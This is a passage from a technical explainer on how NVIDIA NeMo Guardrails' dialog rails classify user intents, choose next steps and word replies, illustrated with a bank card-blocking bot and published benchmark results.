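| Dialogflow | Extra label, 100 examples | 91.7 | 14.0 |
| Dialogflow | Threshold | 90.8 | 26.7 |
| Rasa | Extra label, 250 examples | 90.9 | 66.0 |

BERT rarely confused one intent with another, but it accepted about half of the messages it should have rejected. Training on in-scope messages teaches a classifier to distinguish the 150 intents, but a request for sports results may still look more like one of them than the others. Out-of-scope messages have little in common, so a hundred examples can't represent them all.

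The thresholds were also sensitive to the amount of training data. Rasa's out-of-scope recall with a threshold was 31.2% with 100 training messages per intent and 1.0% with 50, even though the researchers chose the threshold separately for each amount.

Trained classifiers now have little room to improve on in-scope messages. *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, 2026) reports 98.0% on the in-scope part of CLINC150 and 94.1% on Banking77, a public set of bank messages with 77 intents. The figures come from the company that built the system, and the researchers chose the banking score as the best of three runs after seeing the test results. The three runs averaged 94.0%.

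### False matches and missed matches

A bot that can reject messages makes two kinds of error. In a false match, it assigns a message a form that doesn't fit, which puts the user in the wrong flow. In a missed match, a message fits a form but the bot sends it to the fallback. Larson and colleagues reported recall because they considered false matches worse. They reasoned that a false match gives the user a completely wrong response, while a fallback at least invites the user to try again or explains what the bot can do.

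Developers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose the bank bot matches by embeddings and receives 1,000 messages, of which 900 fit one of its forms and 100 don't. The counts below are invented and leave out messages that fit one form but are matched to another.

| Threshold | Missed matches (of 900) | False matches (of 100) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
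| 0.70 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 130 | 20 | 150 |

If the bank counts all errors equally, 0.70 is the best threshold. If it considers one false match as bad as five missed ones, the order is reversed, with weighted totals of 20 + 5 × 60 = 320 for 0.70, 260 for 0.75 and 230 for 0.80. With these counts, 0.70 is best if a false match is less than twice as bad as a missed one, 0.80 is best if it is more than 3.5 times as bad, and 0.75 is best in between.

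How much weight to give wrong matches relative to missed ones depends on the flow. Hearing an unwanted account balance wastes a few seconds of a customer's time, but a customer whose working card the bot blocks may be unable to pay for a hotel. Missed matches can also do harm. If a thief has the card, every message the customer has to rephrase gives the thief more time. The embeddings-only setting nevertheless has a single threshold for all forms.

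### Language models against trained classifiers

Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared the two approaches on CLINC150 in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* They trained RoBERTa, a language model of BERT's generation, on the labelled messages. They gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 no examples, only the list of intents and the option to label a message out of scope. The test had 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope messages.

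| | RoBERTa, trained | Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Out-of-scope recall | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy on all 5,500 messages | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Median time per message | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |
| Cost per 1,000 messages | No charge per message | $0.25 |

The in-scope scores differ by nearly seven points, though Rodrigues and Vas describe them as comparable. They call the overall result a statistical tie, but the tie depends on the mix of messages in the test, 18% of which were out of scope. If only 5% of a bot's messages were out of scope, the same rates would give RoBERTa about 94% overall and Claude 89%. If half were, RoBERTa would fall to 77% and Claude would reach 87%. A bank therefore needs to know what share of its customers' messages are out of scope before it can use such a comparison.

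The published percentages and F1 scores are also enough to work out roughly how many errors of each kind the two systems made:

| Outcome | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope message rejected (missed match) | 10 | 160 |
| In-scope message given the wrong intent | 170 | 330 |
| Out-of-scope message accepted (false match) | 419 | 144 |

Claude rejected far more messages than RoBERTa, both in-scope and out-of-scope. It caught most of the out-of-scope messages but also sent about 160 users with supported requests to the fallback, compared with about 10 for RoBERTa. Claude's higher recall is therefore partly due to rejecting more messages overall.

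The LLM has a clear advantage when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on the first app and 0% on the second, because it could not output the second app's labels. Claude scored about 94% on both and needed only the new list to switch. A bank that adds a flow every month would have to retrain a classifier each time.

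Rodrigues and Vas also tested matching by embeddings with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the default embedding model in NeMo Guardrails. The system gave each message the intent of the closest sample, much as the toolkit does in its embeddings-only mode, but without a threshold. With five samples per intent, it got 64.2% of all 5,500 messages right. Using all the training messages raised this to 75.1%, still well below RoBERTa and Claude.

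These results don't carry over directly to dialog rails. Claude was given every intent and an explicit way to reject a message, while the toolkit's default prompt contains five samples and no such option. CLINC150 has also been public since 2019, so some of it may have been in Claude's training data. The researchers tested only one LLM.

### Combining the two

A bot can use a small classifier for easy messages and call an LLM only for doubtful ones. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, tested such a hybrid at Telepathy Labs, a company with a dialogue system in daily use. Their classifier, DistilBERT, always chooses one of the known intents. A second program measures how unusual the message is compared with the training messages. If the result is above a threshold, the software sends the message to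 Llama 3.1-8B with descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents. The LLM then either picks one or labels the message out of scope.

The researchers needed only five training messages per intent to tune the LLM for this task, and they did not collect any out-of-scope messages. They used each training message twice, once with its correct intent among the candidates and once with three wrong intents as the candidates and "out of scope" as the right answer.

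For testing they used messages that people had sent to real chatbots in three businesses. They compared the hybrid with an earlier method that calls an LLM, Mistral-7B, in two steps:

| Chatbot | Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop | Hybrid | 0.759 | 0.840 | 0.784 |
| Mattress shop | Two-step LLM | 0.767 | 0.715 | 0.751 |
| Fitness supplements | Hybrid | 0.830 | 0.744 | 0.791 |
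| Fitness supplements | Two-step LLM | 0.736 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Online gaming | Hybrid | 0.557 | 0.748 | 0.710 |
| Online gaming | Two-step LLM | 0.411 | 0.950 | 0.739 |

On the gaming data, the two-step method has the better F1 score even though it got only 41% of the supported requests right. About 68% of the test messages are out of scope, which favors a system that rejects a lot. Zaera and colleagues therefore consider the two-step method of little practical use, but their own method's 56% accuracy on supported requests is also too low for a bank.

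The hybrid mislabels an out-of-scope message whenever the first program doesn't flag it as unusual, because the message then never reaches the LLM and keeps the classifier's label. Depending on the threshold, 70% to 96% of the out-of-scope messages to the supplements shop reached the LLM, and the rest became false matches. The toolkit's embeddings-only mode has the same weakness when it passes only low-scoring messages to the LLM.

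On 6,492 messages from the company's own system, the F1 score with an untuned Llama fell from 0.831 when few messages went to the LLM to 0.748 when all of them did. With tuning, the score stayed at about 0.85 in every setting. When the tuned LLM handled every message, it found 70% of the out-of-scope ones, but only about half of the messages it rejected were out of scope. The researchers call the hybrid efficient but do not publish its cost or response times.

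A small embedding model can also reject out-of-scope messages on its own. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedting*, used the toolkit's default embedding model but did not use the single threshold. Their software divides each intent's training messages into two clusters and calculates a radius for each cluster based on how spread out its messages are. It rejects any message that falls outside all the clusters.

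In one test on Banking77, the researchers trained the system on three quarters of the intents and treated the rest as out of scope. As in the case of the declined card, the unknown messages were about banking. The system's F1 score for out-of-scope messages was 86.5, against 69.4 for the best of seven older methods. But it scored only 70.3 for the known intents, against 85.9 for that older method. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small models that label the accepted messages, though missed matches at the rejection stage would also reduce it. They didn't compare their system with an LLM.

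### Missed matches in daily use

Most of this research uses messages that crowd workers wrote on request or that researchers relabelled for the purpose. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that a bot had actually rejected over six months. The bot was a German-language voice assistant on a smartwatch, mostly for people between 60 and 90. It used Dialogflow with a threshold on the classifier's confidence, and 6–7% of all requests ended in the fallback.

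After removing duplicates and mid-dialogue replies, the researchers sorted 3,030 rejected utterances by hand. About 71% were background speech or other sounds not meant for the assistant, a problem that a typed chat doesn't have. Another 24% (731 utterances) were clear requests for something the assistant could do, and only 3% (103) were clear requests for something it couldn't. So when a user made a clear request and got the fallback, the cause was usually a missed match. The data contain only rejected utterances, so they don't show how many false matches the same threshold let through.

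Schneider and colleagues then tried to recover the missed requests. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, applied to embeddings put 84% of the intended utterances in the right category. A small version of Gemma 4, with about 4 billion parameters, got 75% right. The embedding took about 40 milliseconds to compute, and the LLM took about 270 to answer. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on labelled fallbacks from the same assistant, and the researchers used small LLMs with step-by-step reasoning turned off to save time. Their result is therefore compatible with Claude Haiku's better performance on CLINC150.

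In one experiment relevant to the toolkit's default prompt, Schneider and colleagues described to the LLM only the five skills that another classifier ranked most likely, instead of all 18 of the assistant's skills. Gemma's accuracy fell from 75% to 68%, and that of Qwen 3.5, another small model, from 76% to 72%, although Qwen's average F1 across the categories rose slightly. The likely explanation is that the right skill was sometimes missing from the prompt, so the model couldn't choose it, but they didn't check how often this happened. For a bot with a few dozen forms, it may be worth listing all of them in the prompt.

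A longer prompt costs more, and LLM prices vary widely. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), a comparison on general tasks such as search and sorting texts, puts the cost of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,431 times that of an embedding model of similar quality. A much cheaper LLM may be good enough to choose among a bank's forms.

### No current model has a published score

The latest dialog-rail results in NVIDIA's documentation were added on 13 March 2024, for gemini-1.0-pro and text-bison. Nobody appears to have published results from the same test for a current model.

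Researchers have tested newer models on related tasks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) covers 41 models that anyone can download, using test sets that include Banking77 and CLINC150. One model scored close to zero because it used its 20-token allowance on reasoning before it gave an answer. Developers who connect a reasoning model to a step that expects a short phrase could run into the same problem. But the models in these tests chose an intent without the toolkit's sample search or flows.

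*CoDial* (2025) is the closest thing to a new test of dialog rails. It ran Colang flows on a modified copy of NeMo Guardrails 0.11 with models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, but it evaluated its own design, in which an LLM writes the Colang code for a task. It also gave the system the recorded history of each conversation instead of the system's own earlier replies, so a mistake in one turn couldn't affect the next.

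A bank can run NVIDIA's testing tool on its own bot. By default, the tool sets aside 30% of the samples for testing, up to three per form, so a bot with four user forms is tested on at most 12 messages. For a useful estimate, the bank would need several hundred, including out-of-scope messages it has collected and labelled itself. It should also count false and missed matches separately, and note which false matches would have led to a blocked card.

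## How the flow engine chooses the next step

Once a message has a canonical form, the flow engine compares that form with the developer's flows to find the bot's next step. The bank's script contains a next step for `report lost card` but none for `report declined card`. When there is none, the toolkit by default prompts the language model to propose one, so the conversation depends on another guess by the model.

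### Events and the loop

Colang 1.0 treats a conversation as a series of events. An event records that something has happened, such as the arrival of a message, or that something should happen, such as the start of an action. A user's silence or click also counts as an event. Rebedea and colleagues chose this design because they thought flow charts and similar techniques could not represent conversations as flexible as those people have with an LLM.

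The bank bot needs eight kinds of event:

| Event | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `UtteranceUserActionFinished` | The customer has sent a message |
| `UserIntent` | The message has a canonical form |
| `StartInternalSystemAction` | An action should start |
| `ContextUpdate` | A variable has a new value |
| `InternalSystemActionFinished` | The action has ended |
| `BotIntent` | The bot should send a certain message |
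| `StartUtteranceBotAction` | The text of the reply is ready |
| `Listen` | The bot waits for the customer |

After each event, the engine checks whether any flow has a next step. If one does, the engine carries out the step, which produces more events, and then checks again. According to NVIDIA, the loop runs until it produces a `Listen` event, which happens when no steps are left.

In Colang 1.0 all flows are active by default, as NVIDIA's *What's Changed* explains, so the engine compares new events with every flow in the script. A flow that hasn't begun waits for the event on its first line, and one that has begun waits for the event after the last line it reached. After the bot has asked which card is missing, the lost-card flow waits for `specify card`, while the balance flow still waits for `ask balance`. According to NVIDIA, the engine computes the next step from the history of events,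 so a customer's second message can continue a flow that began with the first.

The toolkit's own stages are also flows. The one that produces canonical forms is very short:

```
define flow generate user intent
  event UtteranceUserActionFinished(final_transcript="...")
  execute generate_user_intent
```

Any message from a customer starts this flow, and its one action finds the form. The bank can add its own checks to the same loop. In an example from NVIDIA, a flow runs a fact-checking action after the bot answers a question about a report. If the accuracy score is below 0.5, the flow removes the answer and has the bot tell the user it doesn't know.

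### The lost-card flow, event by event

Suppose a customer has logged in to the bank's app and writes "I can't find my card". The engine processes these events, which follow the format of an example published by NVIDIA. The list omits the search for relevant documents that comes before each reply.

```
UtteranceUserActionFinished    "I can't find my card"
StartInternalSystemAction      generate_user_intent
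InternalSystemActionFinished   generate_user_intent
UserIntent                     report lost card
BotIntent                      ask which card
StartInternalSystemAction      generate_bot_message
InternalSystemActionFinished   generate_bot_message
StartUtteranceBotAction        "Which card have you lost?"
Listen
```

The first three events after the message produce its canonical form. The form matches the first line of the lost-card flow, so the engine takes the next line, `bot ask which card`, and turns it into a `BotIntent` event. The engine doesn't use the model to make that choice. The line after that is `user specify card`, which requires a message from the user, so the turn ends and the bot waits.

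The customer then answers "It's my debit card":

```
UtteranceUserActionFinished    "It's my debit card"
StartInternalSystemAction      generate_user_intent
InternalSystemActionFinished   generate_user_intent
UserIntent                     specify card
StartInternalSystemAction      check_identity
ContextUpdate                  verified = True
InternalSystemActionFinished   check_identity
StartInternalSystemAction      block_card
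ContextUpdate                  blocked = True
InternalSystemActionFinished   block_card
BotIntent                      confirm card blocked
StartInternalSystemAction      generate_bot_message
InternalSystemActionFinished   generate_bot_message
StartUtteranceBotAction        "I've blocked your debit card."
Listen
```

This turn contains three steps from the script: the identity check, the block and the confirmation. The engine waits for each action to finish before it looks for the next step, so it can store the result of `check_identity` in `$verified` and use it to choose a branch. If the result had been `False`, the next event would have been a `BotIntent` for `refuse unverified request`, and `block_card` would not have run. The toolkit can handle other conversations while the bank's system works on the request, so only this customer has to wait.

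### Priorities, and steps that the model invents

Each flow has a priority, a number that settles which step the engine takes when several flows offer one. The default is 1. NVIDIA uses a lower priority for the built-in flow that asks the model for a step:

```
define flow generate next step
  priority 0.9

  user ...
  execute generate_next_step
```

The three dots match any canonical form, so this built-in flow offers a step after every customer message. When the form is `report lost card`, the bank's own flow also offers a step, which the engine chooses because that flow's priority is 1 and the built-in flow's is 0.9. When the form is `report declined card`, only the built-in flow offers a step. A different built-in flow, which produces replies, has a priority of 100 so that the bot sends a message before the engine moves on to the next line of the script.

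For `report declined card`, the software searches the developer's configuration for the most similar flows, puts up to five of them into a prompt and asks the LLM to predict the next step. The bank has only three flows (for lost cards, balances and politics), so all would fit. Rebedea and colleagues ran this call at temperature 0, as they did for canonical forms. They hoped the model would generalize from the examples. For instance, if a travel bot has a flow for booking bus tickets and a customer wants a flight, the model should come up with a similar flow for flights.

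With the customer whose card was declined in Spain, the middle of the event list would change as follows:

```
UserIntent                     report declined card
StartInternalSystemAction      generate_next_step
InternalSystemActionFinished   generate_next_step
BotIntent                      explain declined card
```

The bank never defined `explain declined card`. The model made up this form for the bot's message, as it did for the customer's, and must also write the reply. It could instead have copied `bot ask which card` from the lost-card flow, which would also be a sensible question here.

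According to NVIDIA, the next step can also be an action, whether a flow or the model supplies it. Letting the model supply an action is useful if a customer makes a new kind of request that an existing action can answer. It is risky if the model proposes `execute block_card`, because the line `if $verified` applies only inside the lost-card flow. A bank that leaves this feature on should therefore put an identity check inside the `block_card` action as well.

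The model also plays a smaller part in later steps than the travel example suggests. According to NVIDIA's code documentation, the software currently generates a next step only right after it identifies the user intent in a customer's message. After the model's step, the turn continues only if a written flow supplies another one. A longer procedure without a script would therefore need a new proposal from the model after each customer message.

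### A right first step can hide a lost script

If the model writes `report missing card` for "I can't find my card", it may still generate `bot ask which card` as the next step. The customer then gets the right question, but the lost-card flow has not started.

| Point in the conversation | Form is `report lost card` | Form is `report missing card` |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't find my card" | The flow supplies `ask which card` | The model proposes `ask which card` |
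| Flow waiting for `specify card` | Lost-card flow | None |
| "It's my debit card" | The flow supplies `check_identity` | The model proposes another step |

In the right-hand column, the model might propose `check_identity`, skip to `block_card`, or tell the customer to call the bank. The software will also correctly record the second message as `specify card`, but this doesn't help because no flow is waiting for it.

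The 2023 test of NeMo Guardrails could not detect this problem because it scored only a single next step. In a procedure with several steps, some conversations with a wrong form but a right next step would already have left the script. The form score is therefore the better guide to how often a customer enters the written procedure.

The bank can replace the model's guesses with a fixed response, since NVIDIA allows developers to override the built-in flow. It should also be able to use the priorities directly, by adding a flow that begins with `user ...`, has a priority of 0.95 and offers to connect the customer to an employee. This flow would rank below every ordinary flow but above the model's guesses. The bot would then make this offer to customers whose messages have an unexpected form, including some whose request the script covers under another name.

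### What Colang 2.0 changes

In Colang 2.0, the developer must turn on each part of this process. A script starts in a flow called `main`, and other flows take effect only if `main` activates them or another flow calls them. User and bot messages are also flows. By convention, developers use the past tense for user actions and the imperative for bot actions.

The lost-card part of the bank bot could look like this:

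```
import core
import llm

flow main
  activate llm continuation
  activate handling lost card

flow user reported lost card
  user said "I lost my card"
    or user said "My card is missing"

flow handling lost card
  user reported lost card
  bot ask which card
  user specified card
  $verified = await CheckIdentityAction
  if $verified
    $blocked = await BlockCardAction
    bot confirm card blocked
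  else
    bot refuse unverified request
```

The other user and bot messages need similar definitions, with `bot say` instead of `user said` for the bot. The keyword `await` replaces `execute` and still makes the flow wait for the result. A developer can instead write `start` to run an action in the background, which Colang 1.0 does not allow.

Variables in Colang 1.0 are global, so `$verified` keeps its value after the lost-card flow has ended. The lost-card and balance flows each run a new identity check before they test the variable, but another flow that only tested it could rely on an old result. In Colang 2.0, a variable belongs to a single flow unless the developer declares it global.

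The line `activate llm continuation` turns on the model. Without it, the bot recognizes only the exact sentences in the script. NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails* gives the example of a bot whose script lists "hi" and "hello" as greetings. With the line added, the same bot also recognizes "hello there!" as a greeting, and the model answers "how are you?", for which the script has no flow. Developers don't have this choice in Colang 1.0, because defining one user message turns on both the dialog rails and the model.

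The setting combines three flows, which a developer can also activate separately, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Flows*:

| Flow | When it uses the model |
|---|---|
| `generating user intent for unhandled user utterance` | The message matches no sample, so the model finds an intent |
| `continuation on unhandled user intent` | The script has no flow for the intent, so the model writes one |
| `continuation on undefined flow` | The script calls a flow that doesn't exist, so the model writes it |

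The first two correspond to finding a form and inventing a step, so a developer can use one without the other. One of NVIDIA's example bots uses only the first, together with a helper flow that records intents. The bot has one scripted exchange, in which it says goodbye. It recognizes "ok I'll leave" and responds, but doesn't answer "what can you do for me". For a bank, this combination lets customers phrase a request however they like while the procedures stay in the script. The bank would still need a response for requests the script doesn't cover, and NVIDIA's *Interaction Loop* shows where to put one. The developer writes a branch for any unhandled intent and can add others, such as one for a user who has been silent for 12 seconds.

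Another example also activates the second flow. The example's script covers only insults and political questions, and the bot refuses to respond to either. When a user asks for a joke, the model tells one, so scripting these two refusals doesn't confine the bot to a particular task.

The third flow could hide a programming error. If the bank's developer misspells `bot confirm card blocked`, the model may write a plausible confirmation anyway. A developer who wants the script to be complete should leave this flow off, at least during testing.

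In a tutorial also called *LLM Flows*, NVIDIA justifies the feature by arguing that a developer can never describe every path a conversation might take. That is true of conversations in general, but less so of a procedure for blocking cards, because the bank knows which steps it will allow.

### What the extra calls cost

Dialog rails in the 2023 toolkit triple the time and cost, which Rebedea and colleagues attribute to the three stages, each with its own model call. The software can't save time by sending the calls together, because it needs the form before it can ask for the next step, and the step before it can ask for the reply. The examples in the prompts add slightly more time and cost.

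However, the number of calls depends on how much the developer has written. A scripted step doesn't need a call, and neither does a fixed reply:

| How the software handles the message | Form | Next step | Reply | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching flow | Model | Model | Model | 3 |
| Written flow, generated reply | Model | Script | Model | 2 |
| Written flow, fixed reply | Model | Script | Script | 1 |
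| Embedding match, written flow, fixed reply | Embeddings | Script | Script | 0 |

NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* gives an example of the third row. A user types "Hello!", and the software makes a single model call to find the form. A message from the customer with the lost card can also need just one call, since the flow supplies every step after the form. If the bank also writes the replies, the model only has to produce a phrase of two or three words in each turn. The bank's own systems take additional time to check an identity or block a card. The threefold cost is therefore most typical of conversations that the bank's flows don't cover.

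### Single-call mode

Rebedea and colleagues were already looking into whether one call could produce the form, the next step and the reply together. NVIDIA added this as "single call" mode in version 0.6.0. The developer turns it on in the configuration:

```
rails:
  dialog:
    single_call:
      enabled: True
      fallback_to_multiple_calls: True
```

The second setting makes the software return to separate calls if the single call fails. This fallback is on by default, but single-call mode is off. NVIDIA recommends the mode mainly for bots that answer questions from a collection of documents, where it saves time and tokens. Those bots rarely need to do anything except reply.

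According to NVIDIA, the model cannot choose actions as next steps in this mode. If a customer asks for something new, the model can answer in words but can't call `get_balance` to look up a figure. NVIDIA's wording does not rule out actions in written flows, such as `block_card` after `specify card`.

The limit on actions may suit a bank because it prevents the model from inventing a step that blocks a card. But if the single call fails, the fallback to separate calls makes this possible again, so a bank that chooses single-call mode for this reason should also turn off the fallback. The current NVIDIA configuration reference still lists both settings but does not mention the limit, so the bank should check that it still applies in its release.

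### Engines and reasoning models in late 2026

Dialog rails still run only on LLMRails, the older of the toolkit's two engines. NVIDIA added the faster IORails engine in release 0.21.0 as an option for certain input and output checks. Developers can now let the toolkit choose the engine. It uses IORails if that engine can run everything in the configuration, and otherwise uses LLMRails and logs the reason.

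One dialog flow can therefore move an entire bot to the older engine, including input and output checks that could have run on the newer one, IORails. The bot then cannot use some features that NVIDIA built only for IORails. One of these starts generating a reply while the input checks are still running and discards it if a check blocks the message. Another limits how many requests the software handles at once. Developers who set the toolkit to require IORails get an error if they include a dialog flow. Adding dialog rails to IORails would take more than a new setting because the engine does not keep the state of a conversation.

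It is less clear whether dialog rails work with reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In the notes for release 0.14.0, NVIDIA stated that it did not support using advanced reasoning models with dialog rails. The developers also added a check that forbids combining dialog rails with reasoning traces, according to *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.14.0*, a copy of their list of changes.

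NVIDIA's notes give no reason, but the design suggests one. The first stage expects a short phrase such as `report lost card`, so the engine has nothing to match when a model begins by reasoning at length about what the customer might mean. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* also warns that reasoning traces can trigger output rails by mistake.

Release 0.18.0 removed one likely cause by putting the trace in a separate field instead of in front of the bot's message, according to *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.18.0*. Without the trace, the rest of the answer could be an ordinary canonical form. NVIDIA now lists the handling of reasoning traces as a feature of both engines, but that entry doesn't mention dialog rails. In the notes for release 0.22.0, NVIDIA announces support for reasoning models only on IORails, and the notes for release 0.24.0 neither repeat nor withdraw the old restriction.

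Support for the combination is therefore unconfirmed. A bank that wants a reasoning model should first check whether its release accepts the configuration, then run complete conversations through each flow. It should check the event log as well as the replies, because a model can produce the right question even when the lost-card flow never started.

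## How the reply is worded

The line `bot confirm card blocked` in a flow determines what kind of message the chatbot sends next, but not its wording. The toolkit either sends text that the developer wrote for that step or has the LLM write it. The choice hardly matters for `bot ask which card`, but it matters for a confirmation, because customers may rely on its exact wording to know what the bank has done.

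### Messages written in advance

The software first looks for a predefined message with the same name as the step. If there is one, NVIDIA says the bot uses the exact text. The bank could add this definition:

```
define bot confirm card blocked
  "I've blocked your card. You can order a new one in the app."
```

The developer can still let the text vary. NVIDIA allows conditions in the text as well as variables such as `$balance`, so one definition could cover both debit and credit cards. If the definition lists several versions, the bank has to approve all of them, since the bot could send any one. An output rail can also change the message afterwards, for example to mask sensitive data. According to NVIDIA, a flow can switch off the output rails for the next message by setting `$skip_output_rails` to `True`.

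If the step name in a flow doesn't match the name of a predefined message, the model chooses the wording, as with undefined flows in Colang 2.0. Misspellings are easy to make, and a sample flow in NVIDIA's Colang 1.0 syntax guide contains the line `bot expess welcome back`. The problem doesn't show in the event list, because the action `generate_bot_message` runs after every bot step, even when the text is predefined. But the toolkit's summary of model calls lists a task called `generate_bot_message` only if the model wrote the reply, so a bank that wants fixed wording can search for that entry in the summaries from its test conversations.

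### Messages that the model writes

If the step has no predefined message, the software searches the developer's bot messages for the ones most relevant to the step and puts them into a prompt as examples. If the bot has a collection of documents, the software searches those too and adds the best passages, according to NVIDIA. For the bank bot, the main parts of the prompt might look like this:

```
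# Passage from the bank's documents:
The bank refunds payments made with a lost card,
unless the customer kept the PIN with the card.

# This is how the bot talks:
bot report balance
  "Your balance is $balance."

# This is the current conversation:
[earlier messages, with their forms]
user "It's my debit card"
  specify card
bot confirm card blocked
```

The model then writes the text of the reply. It might write "I've blocked your debit card" or "I've blocked your debit card, and we'll refund any payments you didn't make". The second version is also a confirmation, so it fits the step name, but it adds a promise that no flow contains and leaves out the condition about the PIN. The flow engine cannot detect this because it works with the step name and does not compare the text with it.

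The general instruction at the top of the prompt can make such additions more likely. In NVIDIA's tutorial prompt, the bot is "talkative and provides lots of specific details". That wording suits a demonstration, but a bank should replace it.

Developers can also give instructions for a single message. In Colang 1.0, they put a comment above the bot's line in the flow, and the software copies it into the prompt. NVIDIA's *Bot Message Instructions* shows the step `bot express greeting` with two different comments. The first is an instruction to reply very formally and have the bot introduce itself. The model's reply describes the bot's mathematical skills, but it begins with "Hello there!", which is not very formal. The second is an instruction to reply informally and include a joke, and the reply has one about a mathematician who is afraid of negative numbers.

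The bank could write `# Do not mention refunds` above its confirmation. This would probably help, but it is an instruction in a prompt and has the same weakness as "Do not discuss politics". Programmers also have to be careful with notes to themselves, because a comment such as `# TODO: add refund wording` in that position would go to the model too.

Colang 2.0 makes the choice between the two methods easier to see. `bot say` with a quoted sentence sends that sentence, while `bot say ...` has the model write the text based on a description at the top of the flow.

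No published score measures how often generated replies contain additions like the refund promise. In the 2023 test of the toolkit, Rebedea and colleagues scored only the chit-chat bot's replies, because the banking bot had no predefined messages to compare replies with. With text-davinci-003, 91% of the chit-chat bot's replies and 90% of its next steps were right.

### Temperature

Rebedea and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0 when it chose forms and next steps, but at 0.7 or 1 when it wrote replies. They give no reason for the difference. A higher temperature makes replies more varied, which is useful in conversation but harmful when the model is choosing between flows. The complete sample configuration in NVIDIA's current reference also sets the main model to 0.7.

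At temperature T, the software in effect raises the model's probability for each possible token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that the model has written "I've blocked your debit card." and can continue in three ways. The probabilities at temperature 1 are invented, and each continuation counts as one token:

| Continuation | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
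|---|---|---|---|
| End of the reply | 100% | 89.4% | 80% |
| Offer of a new card | 0% | 9.8% | 17% |
| Promise of a refund | 0% | 0.8% | 3% |

In 10,000 confirmations, the bot would promise a refund about 300 times at temperature 1 and about 80 times at 0.7. At 0.7, a tester who tried the flow 50 times would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing the promise.

Temperature 0 removes this kind of rare addition, but it doesn't make the reply correct. If the passage about refunds makes the promise the most probable continuation, the bot will repeat it to nearly every customer, though a tester would notice that quickly.

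### What a check on the output adds

The toolkit's built-in output rails include filters for unsafe content, a mask for sensitive data, and several LLM-based checks. According to NVIDIA, the general LLM-based check, `self check output`, makes a separate model call to decide whether the bot may send the reply.

Rebedea and colleagues tested an early version on 200 requests, half of them harmful. With text-davinci-003 and only an input check, the system blocked 87% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. Adding the output check raised these figures to 97% and 5%. But the output check tested whether the reply was legal, ethical and harmless, so a friendly promise of a refund would probably pass.

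Two other checks are closer to the bank's problem. The fact-checking rail uses an LLM to judge whether the retrieved passages support the reply. In the 2023 test, half the answers were correct and half were plausible rewrites that the evidence didn't support, and the models judged about 80% of them correctly. That accuracy would be useful against invented refunds, but the check could also block true statements. "I've blocked your debit card" is true because of what the bank's system just did, but no passage in the bank's documents supports it.

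The hallucination rail has the model answer the same question several times and then checks whether the answers agree. Rebedea and colleagues tried it on 20 questions with false premises, such as when an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. Text-davinci-003 by itself identified none of them as unanswerable, and the rail caught 70%. This method could catch the refund promise if it appears in one reply out of thirty, because the other answers would probably leave it out. If the model makes the promise every time, the answers agree and the reply passes.

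The bank can also write its own policy for `self check output`, such as a rule that no reply may promise money. The second model then has a narrower task than the first, but it can still misjudge a reply. A simple program that searches replies for "refund" is predictable and takes almost no compute, but it would miss "you'll get the money back".

### When the text arrives before the check

Many chatbots stream their replies, which means that they show the text piece by piece while the model is still writing. This conflicts with checking the whole reply first. By default, the toolkit does not stream a reply that has to pass an output rail, and a developer who tries to do so gets an error. The developer must first turn on streaming for output rails, which by default has these settings, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*:

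```
rails:
  output:
    streaming:
      enabled: True
      chunk_size: 200
      context_size: 50
      stream_first: True
```

The software collects 200 tokens and runs the output rails on them. For the next 200, it includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the rails can recognize a problem that spans both chunks. When the most important setting, `stream_first`, is `True`, customers receive the tokens before the rails check them. If a rail then blocks the chunk, the stream ends with an error message, but the customer has already seen the text.

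If a bank bot streams text before checking it, the customer would have a short reply in full before any rail ran. A confirmation with a refund promise is perhaps 20 tokens long, far less than one chunk. Setting `stream_first` to `False` prevents this, but then the software holds a short reply until it is complete, and the customer gains nothing from streaming. Leaving streaming off is simplest for such a bot.

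NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends streaming for customer-support bots and claims that checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe content from being exposed. That is true only when `stream_first` is off, but the article's sample configuration turns it on. The article also warns that objectionable text "might have already been sent to the user" and leaves the developer's application to handle that.

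Other companies have chosen different defaults. Amazon's Bedrock checks each chunk of a streamed reply before sending it to the user unless the developer selects another mode, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). By default, OpenAI's guardrail library finishes all checks before showing any output, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the library's streaming mode as less safe.

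### Choosing from approved messages

Even if every bot step in the script has a prewritten text, the customer may still get generated replies, because the model also words any step it invents, such as `explain declined card`. NVIDIA lets developers override the built-in flow that produces replies, so the bank could send a fixed apology for those steps. A stricter design never lets the model write to the customer.

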